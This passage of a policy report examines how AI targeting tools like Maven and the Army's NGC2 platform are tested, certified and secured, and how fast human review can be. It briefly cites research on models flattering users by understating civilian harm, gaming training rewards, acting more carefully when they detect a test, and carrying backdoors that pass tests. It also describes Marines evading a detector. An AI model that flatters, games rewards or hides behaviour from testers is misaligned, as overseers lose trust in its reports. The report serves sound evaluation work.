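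Targeting does not need failure rates as low as one in a billion, so testing is more useful here than the aviation argument might suggest. A well-funded test programme can show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, especially since a computer can run thousands of labelled pictures through a detector in minutes. The greater difficulty is that conditions in war soon stop matching those of the test.

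### What makes a good test result go out of date

#### New terrain

*Point, click, destroy* describes failures that no number of extra trials in Afghanistan would have revealed. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time there succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

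Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, call such a change a context shift. Their civilian examples include models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They note that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance getting worse, as the soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises did when the weather changed. A missed launcher is harder to notice than a false alarm on a rock because the system marks nothing on the screen.

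#### An enemy who adapts

An enemy can also look for cases the testers left out. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test of a detector that engineers had trained for several days on US Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one moved behind branches from a fir tree.

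The detector would have scored well on a random sample of ordinary behaviour, because few people somersault across a field. But once opponents know a trick, they may use it every time, so an error that was rare in testing can become common in battle. Testers can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to try to fool the detector and reporting how long the team needed. That result still doesn't show how often the detector would fail against the next enemy, who may be more inventive.

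#### Model updates

Updates can fix these problems, but they also replace the component the testers examined. Manson tells Bateman that Maven's models were not ready for Ukraine, snow or tanks at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. Staff collected more satellite pictures and had the models retrained overnight. According to Hvylya, Vice Admiral Whitworth of the geospatial agency said Maven's code could change within a day.

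Retraining overnight made sense, since a model that cannot recognise tanks in snow is of little use in a Ukrainian winter. But by morning the new model had almost no test record, and the retraining may have made it worse at something else. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored pictures and examine every case where the new one does worse. They also need pictures that earlier tests didn't use, because a model that developers keep adjusting to one test set gradually becomes good at only that set.

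With the 90-day development cycle that Probasco describes, supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take about 33 new, independent pictures a day. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting commercial models would raise that to 100 a day. The computing is easy, but people have to find the pictures and establish what each one shows.

### Testing language models

A vision model that detects launchers has one task, and people can agree on the right answers, but a language model may summarise a report, answer a question about a ship and draft an order within the same hour. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a model once and then deploying it indefinitely no longer works for models that do so many tasks and change so often.

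#### Invented facts

*HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models invented facts in roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries and, in the worst case, answered 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Kane and Chaudhry attribute these rates to "frontier models", which is misleading because the models date from around 2024 and the highest rates belonged to small open models.

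At the lower end of the range, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model declined to answer about 57 percent of the questions, and 27 percent of the answers it did give were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined about 4 percent, and 45 percent of its answers were wrong. Yet GPT-4o answered more than half of all the questions correctly, while the Meta model managed less than a third. The percentage of wrong answers therefore doesn't describe a model well without the share of questions it declined.

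A later benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, takes refusals into account. The company Artificial Analysis published it in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a refusal. Scores can range from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores should not be read as the error rate of whatever now runs in Maven.

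Both benchmarks mainly test a model's recall of its training data. In a headquarters, a model usually works from documents supplied by staff, which should reduce errors but does not prevent them. The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship had intelligence about the cargo manifest and still produced a false conclusion. A relevant test would use reports in the military's own formats, ask questions whose answers the testers already know, and count every claim that the documents do not support. It should also include questions that the documents cannot answer, to check whether the output states that the answer is missing.

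#### Answers that vary

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on the same tasks, with settings intended to remove this randomness, but accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-form advice in a simulated military crisis and found that each model's answers were inconsistent in meaning as well as wording.

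One correct answer in a demonstration is weak evidence. Testers should ask each question many times and report how often the answer changes enough to affect a decision. However, repeating one question 3,000 times measures the model only on that question, so it does not supply 3,000 independent trials.

#### Pleasing the user

Models may also tailor their answers to what a user seems to want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a system could understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also warn that a model rewarded in training for confirmed targets might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments with frontier models, though Rosen and Anderson-Samways report no case in a real targeting system.

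Testers can check for the first problem fairly easily by giving the model the same evidence twice, once with a neutral question and once with a note that the commander is keen to strike, and comparing the two estimates of harm. Any difference comes from the note or from chance, and repeated runs can separate the two.

A model may also recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models could distinguish test questions from real use much better than chance, although not as well as people could. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results will overstate its reliability. Tests that closely resemble real work reduce this risk.

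#### A limited job

Probasco and colleagues accept language models for decision support in principle, but want each one limited to a defined set of tasks on which it has been tested. They worry that users will try products that vendors market as an all-purpose "battle buddy" on untested tasks. Prediction deserves particular doubt, because no amount of data removes all uncertainty about what an enemy will do next.

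This advice makes certification much more practical. Testers can score a task such as "Find every sentence in these reports that mentions the ship's cargo, and show the source." It is harder to score "Tell me whether the ship is a threat," because that combines many tasks, including some where experts would disagree about the right answer.

### What can safety standards supply?

#### DO-178C

Developers of software for civil aircraft usually follow DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. At the strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Their tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself.

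DO-178C requires evidence of how people built and checked the software, but reaching one of its levels does not imply any particular failure rate. Aviation regulators cannot measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, the problem Butler and Finelli described, so they require very careful work instead.

DO-178C's method doesn't transfer well to a neural network. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and a handful of images might exercise every decision in that code. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement such as "do not mistake a lorry for a launcher". DO-178C would still suit the ordinary software around the model. It could support a claim that the coordinates an officer approves are the ones that reach the missile crew.

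Showing that software meets its requirements does not protect against a bad requirement. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software was doing what its designers had specified. Targeting software that displayed an outdated database entry exactly as stored would also be working as specified.

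#### European work on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, tries to fill the gap in guidance for neural networks. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. A developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as altitudes, lighting and weather. The developer has to show that the training data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and measure how well performance carries over to new data. The developer also has to provide a way to detect in service when the aircraft leaves the defined conditions.

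This guidance is the closest match to what a vision model in a kill chain needs. It would have required someone to record that Maven's models were trained mainly on desert images, a bias that *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also notes, and to treat snow as outside their approved conditions. But the guidance assumes that the model stays fixed after approval and that its environment changes slowly. Airliners also don't face opponents who alter runways to deceive them, so an armed force would have to add tests against deception, as well as a much faster way to approve updates.

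#### MIL-STD-882E

Under the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers list the ways a system could cause unintended death or damage, then grade each by severity and probability. Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, the standard grades software by how much control it has over the danger. It requires the most analysis for software that acts alone, and less for software that informs a person who then decides.

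A target recommender could easily fall into the second group. The standard then requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, along with thorough safety tests, but not analysis of the detailed design or code, even where the worst outcome is death. That is reasonable if the officer can check the recommendation against other evidence. But if the officer has 45 seconds and sees only what the software displays, the software has more control than its category suggests. Engineers should choose the category based on what officers can do in the time available.

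MIL-STD-882E has the great advantage of covering the whole system, including its operators, but it does not explain how to test a neural network or how many images to use.

#### Accreditation of vision models

The geospatial agency has a more specialised process. In 2024, it announced a pilot to accredit AI models that interpret satellite and aerial imagery (NGA, 2024). The accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models and how robust these procedures are. The agency has since invited companies to submit their algorithms for a 90-day validation, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Buyers may treat the accredited models as vetted for operational use.

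Examining the procedures can catch serious mistakes, such as testing a model on its training pictures. A commander also needs to know the model's recall and false alarm rate for each type of target and terrain. An accreditation that gave users these figures, with the number of independent trials behind each, would be far more useful than a simple pass.

### Confidence scores, abstention and monitoring

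Since no test can cover every condition, engineers also try to make a model signal when its answer is doubtful.

#### Confidence scores

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each alert. The scores are well calibrated if alerts marked 90 percent are right nine times in ten. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time while its scores indicated 90 percent confidence, as Air Force Times recounts from a Defense One report. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. According to Defense One, the model had learned from a sensor that viewed a missile at an angle, then received images from another that looked almost straight down.

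Engineers can often calibrate a model's confidence scores by comparing them with results on labelled pictures, but the calibration holds only while conditions stay the same. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods and found that calibration worsened with every method as the data moved further from the training data.

A change in the base rate alone can ruin a detector's calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on pictures, half of which show launchers, and alerts marked 90 percent are right nine times in ten. If the detector is then used where only 1 in 100 vehicles is a launcher, there are 99 other vehicles for each launcher, instead of one. For every nine correct alerts there would now be 99 false ones instead of one, so alerts marked 90 percent would be right only about 8 percent of the time. An officer should therefore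 use a displayed "90 percent" only to rank alerts, unless someone has recently checked the figure in the same area.

#### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer and pass doubtful cases to a person. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. One declined only 1 percent of them and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The other declined 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, about a third as many errors.

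Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and scoring it accordingly. If it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. For targeting, a commander would have to choose that threshold, and so decide openly how many missed launchers to accept in order to avoid one false identification.

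Abstention saves the most work when conditions are good. Suppose a detector sends 5 percent of 10,000 vehicles to analysts in clear weather. At 30 seconds per vehicle, the analysts have about four hours of work. If the detector sends 40 percent to them in snow, they have about 33 hours. A force that has cut its staff to suit clear weather will then be tempted to lower the confidence threshold, just when the detector is least reliable. Abstention also does not help when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as the Air Force model did.

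#### Run-time monitoring

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a component while the component is running. In an experimental aircraft, a simple monitor can track the altitude and switch to a trusted autopilot if the AI flies too low. This works well because altitude is easy to measure and the safe limit is known.

A targeting monitor can make some checks of the same kind. It can block a detector's alerts if the picture comes from an untested sensor, snow covers the ground or the model's version is not approved. It can also measure how much a picture differs from the training pictures. But it has no instrument that directly measures whether a vehicle is a launcher. A decoy in an ordinary field under a clear sky would pass all these checks.

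Monitors also produce false alarms, and staff may turn off a monitor that interrupts them too often. A certifier should therefore ask for the monitor's own test results, including how often it stopped the detector without good reason.

Staff can also monitor performance over weeks by recording which alerts turn out to be right. This measures precision if someone establishes the truth of each alert, rather than just counting how often analysts clicked "accept". It reveals little about missed targets. In the earlier example, five of the 9,806 vehicles the detector did not flag were launchers. If an auditor rechecked a random 300 of those vehicles, the sample would have about a 14 percent chance of including any launchers. An easier check is to run recent pictures of known launchers through a copy of the detector each day and count how many it finds. The copy should be disconnected from the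 live target list so that nobody can mistake a test picture for a target.

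## How is the software secured, and can that be done quickly?

An intruder who controls the platform that displays a detector's results can mislead a commander even if the detector has passed every test. An intruder who could only read the platform would learn which sites were on the strike list and could warn the units there to leave. One who could also write to it might move an aimpoint or relabel a site while staff went on trusting the screen. Even slowing the system might be enough to make a strike fail, since in the earlier example a three-minute delay in passing on the target would have let the launcher escape. Shutting the platform down could leave a small targeting cell unable to work.

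### One platform, many suppliers

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, or NGC2, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Gun crews have used it to fire howitzers in exercises. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in a single interface, built around software from Anduril, which also makes drones. The interface gives soldiers one picture of the battlefield instead of many partial ones.

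Each supplier also gives an intruder another possible way in. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting someone tamper with its software. If the suppliers' failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one such intrusion in a year is about 6 percent with six suppliers and about 45 percent with 60. How much an intruder can then reach depends on how well the platform keeps the applications apart. If a weather application can open the target list, someone who tampers with that application could open the list too.

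Maven concentrates risk in a similar way, since it has replaced several older systems. But separate systems are not necessarily safer. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*, the Pentagon and the military services run several systems for managing identities and access. Ryan McArthur, an official in the Pentagon's Office of the Chief Information Officer, complained in December 2026 about having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets". When systems are separate, an account closed in one may stay open in another. A shared platform lets one team close the account everywhere and fix a flaw once.

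### The Army's memo on NGC2

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the official in charge of authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the fullest public account. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The company boasted that the system was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

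Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The platform also kept no log of what users did. Together, these flaws meant that an intruder with one stolen account could have read everything on the platform, and investigators would have had no record of what the intruder saw or changed.

The memo's third complaint was that the platform hosted other companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, though many might have turned out to be harmless. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes him describing a "rush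 to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may be true, but it addresses little of the memo. The memo also concerned who could open what, and a system made of secure components can still be insecure if nobody restricts access to them. It raised concerns about applications supplied by other companies as well.

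Leonel Garciga, then the Army's CIO and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer on the repairs. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, Garciga said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. This is plausible, since 15 people could examine the 600 or so unassessed findings in a working week if each took an hour. But the Army has not published a list of the fixes or an independent test of them.

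Later reports partly support the Army's account. By August 2026, according to Axios, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the platform, and the Army had turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. These changes address the complaint about unchecked software, but there is less evidence on access. Soldiers who once had to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles can now log in once, but that does not show what each of them can open afterwards. The reports also do not say whether the platform now logs what users do.

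Garciga's view that the memo was part of the process deserves some credit, because Chiulli found the flaws in a prototype rather than during a war. Some in Congress wanted more assurance, and the Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army could show that the system worked. The Army has since moved from prototyping to delivery, in June 2026, according to its *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), and has requested $4 billion for further testing and expansion in 2027.

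The memo is about a different system and is not evidence that Maven has the same flaws, but it suggests what a certifier should ask about any platform of this kind.

### What each control proves

Suppose a small company sells an application that spots decoys by comparing radar with photographs, and the Army wants to add it to its targeting platform.

#### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including the components inside those components. Programmers rarely write everything themselves, so the decoy application might contain 300 components written by other people, including one that opens image files. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in that component, the Army can search the lists of all its applications and find every copy within minutes. Without the lists, staff would have to ask dozens of vendors and wait for their answers.

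The list shows only what the supplier says is in the program, so it may be incomplete, and it does not show whether the components are safe. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires these lists for custom software and tells organizations within the department to collect them for commercial products. The instruction also requires a risk assessment of third-party components, including who maintains them and whether a foreign government might influence them.

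#### Signed builds

A build pipeline is a chain of automated tools that turns the source code programmers write into a program a computer can run. In a signed build, the pipeline signs the finished program, and before installing it, the platform checks that the program came from that pipeline and hasn't been altered. The pipeline can also block unsafe software. *Decoding SWFT*, a white paper from Sonatype, which sells such tools, describes rules that stop a build if a component lacks a verified hash or has a known flaw rated above 7 on a ten-point scale.

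A signature offers no protection against an intruder inside the build pipeline. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders added their own code while the company was building its network-management software. The company then signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers, whose computers accepted it as genuine. The attack supports the Pentagon's instruction to treat build pipelines as critical infrastructure with its own authorisation and monitoring. For the most important software, two separate teams can build the same source code and compare hashes of the results. If the tools normally produce identical files, a difference would show that something had changed in one of the pipelines.

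#### Least-privilege access

Under least privilege, each person and program can access only what their work requires. A driver's account might open the map but not the strike list. The decoy application could read pictures and label them, but not change coordinates or send orders. Least privilege, which the NGC2 prototype lacked, limits the damage from a stolen account or a bad application.

A written access policy is weak evidence that its limits work. Testers should log in as a driver, try to open the strike list and report how often they succeed. They should do the same from inside an application. Even if every attempt failed, an officer could still misuse access that the job requires.

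Strict access limits can also cause delays. If an officer is wounded, the replacement needs the same access at once. One solution is an emergency permission that works immediately, expires after a few hours and alerts a supervisor. Without one, soldiers are likely to share passwords, and the log will then show the wrong person.

#### Tamper-evident logs

A log records who did what and when. The software can make tampering evident by storing a hash of the previous entry with each new one. If an intruder changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 creates a mismatch in 502, and so on to the end. An intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to a separate computer that the intruder cannot reach.

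Such a log can show that nobody has edited its past entries, but not that the software recorded every action. To test for missing entries, testers should perform a few hundred known actions and count how many appear in the log.

#### The provenance of model weights

The decoy application contains a trained model, whose weights are the numbers set during training. A hash can prove that the weights on the platform are the ones testers examined. The provenance record should also state who trained the model, what data they used, and which earlier model they started from.

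MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes the Pentagon's instruction, which requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software, in a form "analogous to the SBOM", or software bill of materials. This covers the AI tools that help to write a program, but a model that labels targets needs at least as full a record.

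Even a full record would not prove that the model is safe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when a certain condition occurs. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it. Such a model would have the same hash before, during and after the test. Its provenance would at least show who had the opportunity to tamper with it, and a force could decline models whose training it could not trace.

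### The route to an authorisation to operate

US law requires federal agencies to protect their information systems, and the military does this through the Risk Management Framework, which NIST developed. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a CSET study of why software approvals take so long, follows a fictional drone programme through this process. The decoy application would face many of the same delays.

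Before the formal steps begin, the programme manager needs an authorising official, the senior government leader who will accept the risk. There is no central directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a different area, such as aircraft or logistics. An application that uses drone pictures to help artillery might fall under several of them. At least one programme found officials with a backlog of more than a year.

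The framework has seven steps. In the first, called "prepare", the manager finds out what the chosen official expects. The forms may be on a website that requires special credentials, and some officials keep unclassified forms on classified networks.

Next, the programme categorises the system by how sensitive its information is. A higher category brings more expensive requirements, and the guidance leaves room for disagreement. If the decoy application uses raw intelligence, which usually has a special classification to protect its sources, an intelligence official must also authorise it separately. Carroll expects this double approval to become more common as more intelligence goes into military software.

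The third step is to select controls, which are security requirements such as encrypting stored data. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military systems. NIST intended organisations to choose controls that suit each mission. In practice, many officials care most about a subset but rarely write it down, so the company has to guess which controls matter most to them.

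The company then implements the controls and uploads the evidence. In the assess step, an assessor checks that the evidence matches the system. This check can be as light as a telephone call or as thorough as a physical inspection. Some assessors have asked for documents about physical hardware for systems that run in a cloud. Very few assessors know both the security process and how an AI model works, so the decoy application could pass with complete documents even though nobody had properly examined its model.

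In the authorise step, the application waits for an official who may have only a handful of staff for hundreds of systems. An approval can last up to three years. In the final step, monitor, the programme must keep checking its controls. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll writes that programmes rarely achieve it. A "significant" change may need a new review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. The manager must therefore either install an update without asking and risk breaking the rules, or leave soldiers waiting for a repair.

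No official data show how long authorisation takes. One cybersecurity firm surveyed 20 of its own projects and found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half were delayed in obtaining credentials or access to websites. From such evidence and interviews, Carroll infers that a first authorisation loses most time in the early steps, before anyone has tested the software. If she is right, much of the delay does not make the software more secure.

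Incentives help to explain why the delays persist. An authorising official who approves a system may have to answer for a breach, but has not traditionally had to answer for a delay. Delays can also lead to deaths. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that they firmly believed that a group of civilians had died because of faulty software, and that critical fixes had been waiting for approval. Carroll does not identify the incident, so readers cannot check the claim.

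Congress tried to change these incentives in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act requires deadlines, a way to appeal against delays, written reasons when approvals stall and reports to Congress twice a year. These requirements do not apply to the intelligence agencies, which could still hold up a system that uses their data.

### What the faster routes keep and drop

The Pentagon has several ways to speed up approval, and each relies on different evidence.

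| Route | Evidence it keeps | What it drops or reduces | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous authorisation | A full first approval, automated tests of each update, constant monitoring | A new authorisation for every update | In use; the Army ordered wider adoption in July |
| Software Fast Track | The supplier's evidence, an outside assessment, Pentagon approval | Much of the government's manual review | Announced in April 2025; no public count of approved products |
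| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct | Critical controls, penetration tests for high-risk systems, constant monitoring | Long checklists and one-off assessments | Announced in September 2025; results still unknown |

#### Continuous authorisation

Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team then needs no new authorisation to release an update that passes the automated tests. The Air Force software unit Kessel Run began working this way in 2018, and the Pentagon published criteria for the whole department in 2024. To qualify, a team must monitor its security controls continuously, defend the system actively and build security checks into development.

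This works well for the decoy application once it has its first approval, because an enemy will keep inventing new decoys and the company will keep updating the model. It does little to shorten the first approval. Carroll notes that claims such as "ATO in a day" nearly always describe teams that already had an approved pipeline. The automated tests also cover only what the people who wrote them thought to include, and any retrained model needs accuracy tests as well as security scans.

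In a July 2026 directive, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Army's cybersecurity organisations to adopt continuous authorisation and accept each other's approvals. MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* also reports that Army testers must use automated tests and, where feasible, accept test data from vendors. Vendor data can save months of repeated work, but the Army should choose and run some of the tests itself, since vendors have little reason to share results from tests their products failed.

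#### Software Fast Track

Under Software Fast Track, the supplier submits evidence about its product, an outside assessor reviews it, and the Pentagon decides whether to approve the product. Monitoring continues after that decision, as set out in the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). The law firm PilieroMazza's *SWIFT to Launch May 1* describes the change as moving much of the review from people to machines. Only a government official can accept the risk, even if an outside company has assessed it.

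The value of this route depends heavily on the assessor. In the DoW CIO's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, companies that answered the Pentagon's questions stressed that outside assessors need relevant experience and a high degree of independence. If suppliers could choose and pay their own assessors, the strictest assessors might lose business. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* points to another difficulty, finding assessors with the time and clearances to examine classified software. If such assessors are scarce, Fast Track could shift the delay from the authorising official to the assessor.

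#### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Pentagon announced its broadest reform in September 2025. The official chart, the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations), each corresponding to one or more steps of the older Risk Management Framework. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* says the reform replaces that framework, which overstates the change. The main difference is how staff carry out the steps. Dashboards collect evidence automatically, high-risk systems undergo penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that has become too dangerous.

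Penetration tests are better evidence than a completed checklist because they show what a skilled person could do to the system on a given day. But even if a team fails to break in during two weeks, a state with two years might still succeed.

The reform was still incomplete well into 2026. In February, Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not yet released its update to the framework. In June the Pentagon's CIO, Kirsten Davies, said that changes to the framework and to authorisations would come "later this year", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*. Carroll wrote in August that it was too early to judge the construct, but it seemed best suited to software that already runs in an approved cloud. Drones and other equipment at the front may benefit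 less.

### When security saves time

Automated checks offer the clearest time saving. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which automatically scans code that companies submit. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports the Army's claim that this can cut an evaluation from months to minutes. Evaluations previously took six to eight months or longer for some vendors. The claim covers only the code evaluation, and an official must still decide whether to authorise the system, though Gatekeeper produces standard documents to help. The project's sponsor, acting Army CIO Gabe Chiulli, is apparently the official who signed the NGC2 memo.

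Reusing approvals can save even more. An application that runs on an approved platform can inherit protections such as firewalls and identity checks. According to Carroll, software designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80 percent of its required controls. If the decoy application needed 400 controls, the company would have to handle about 80 itself. At one working day per control, that would save about 320 days of work. However, a fault in an inherited firewall affects every application behind it.

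Approvals from other parts of the military are harder to reuse. Officials may not know an approval exists, may lack access to the documents or may want different ones, so they often start again. Some caution is justified, because the decoy application may be safe at a base in Texas but unsafe at the front, where an enemy could capture a tablet. The second official should examine that difference and accept the rest of the file.

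Checking software during development is also quicker than checking it afterward. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tests NGC2, told Axios that taking a finished system apart for security scans "would take forever". A company may need an hour to fix a flaw it learns of on the day a programmer writes it, but the repair may take longer a year later, when ten other features could depend on the faulty part.

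Good logs save time after an attack. Suppose an intruder gains access to a database of 10,000 site records. If the log shows that the intruder changed 40 records, analysts can recheck them in ten hours, at 15 minutes each. Without a log, they would have to stop using the database or spend 2,500 hours rechecking all 10,000 records.

### When it costs time

Some checks remain slow because they require human judgment. Under the September instruction, developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, give it much the same review as code written by people, and have a person approve any AI change to functions that affect security or safety. An AI tool that writes code ten times faster therefore speeds up delivery by less than that. Reviewers could become the bottleneck, or start approving changes they have barely read.

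Software updates create the hardest choice. Bryon Kroger of the software company Rise8 argues in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (2026) that the Risk Management Framework is slow because people misuse it. He writes that if a system in use has 100 vulnerabilities and a new version has 90, installing the new version is an improvement, and blocking it leaves soldiers less safe. His company has an interest in faster approvals, but his argument, though limited, is sound. The old system is already exposed, so waiting prolongs a risk that officials tend to overlook.

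A certifier should compare what an attacker could do with each version, not just count vulnerabilities, because the new version might remove 11 minor flaws and add one that lets an intruder rewrite coordinates. The certifier can approve an urgent repair to one component quickly if automated tests show that the rest of the program has not changed. A new feature that can write to the target list should wait for a fuller review, even in wartime.

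### Disconnecting a platform that everyone uses

No set of controls will keep out every intruder, so recovery matters as well. Rachel Bondi, a US Navy cyber official, told Federal News Network that she cares about how quickly staff can act on an intrusion, remove the intruder and return to normal. A certifier can time all three in an exercise.

Official time limits for handling cyber incidents are long for a force that strikes hundreds of targets a day. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that the organisations that monitor US military networks have up to 72 hours to triage an incident (judge how serious it is) and 24 hours to report it. At their average pace early in the Iran war, US forces would strike about 1,900 times in 72 hours. Staff would presumably deal with a suspected intrusion into a targeting platform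 sooner, but such a platform should still have its own, much shorter limit.

Staff may also hesitate to disconnect Maven. Isolating one application, as the Army did in its NGC2 test, causes little disruption if other tools can do the job. Shutting down Maven would affect over 100,000 users, and commands might no longer have the older systems it replaced. A watch officer who suspected a problem but had no proof would be under strong pressure to leave it running.

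The pressure is lower if people can work without the platform for a while. At the exercise Axios attended, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. Commands could prepare for outages by keeping a recent, signed copy of the target and no-strike lists on a separate network. They could also switch the platform off without warning during exercises and record how many targets the staff can still check properly each hour.

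## Do human checks still catch errors at this pace?

Some errors will get past every control on the data, models and software, and a person then has to catch them. US officials and Palantir stress that people make the final decision. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, challenged that defence at a congressional human rights hearing in September. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. In many cases, she said, the person deciding lacks the information, time or ability to question the system's recommendation.

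### Forty-five seconds per target

The officer who said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, instead of 30, would have an average of 45 seconds for each, down from two minutes. The times below are assumptions, but they give an idea of which checks fit in that time.

| Check | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read a 120-word summary of the target | 30 | 0:30 |
| Compare the date of last observation with the age limit | 5 | 0:35 |
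| See whether the coordinates match the outline on the map | 10 | 0:45 |
| Study a recent image of the site | 60 | 1:45 |
| Open the report behind the description | 180 | 4:45 |
| Question the analyst who wrote it | 600 | 14:45 |

In 45 seconds, the officer can check whether the record is complete, recent and consistent with the map. In two minutes, the officer can also look at a recent image, which is the first check in the table that compares the record with the site itself. In Minab, such an image would have shown a playground. At the faster rate, the officer therefore has no time for the check that matters most when a record is outdated.

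One officer carrying out all six checks could handle about four targets an hour, so handling 80 an hour would take 20 officers working at the same time.

The officer may also have been the last of several reviewers. If analysts had already studied the images and reports, 45 seconds could be enough to confirm that they had finished their review. The safety of the strike would then depend on the analysts, and a certifier should time their work as well as his. Readers cannot tell from the published figure what anyone had checked before a target reached him.

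### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

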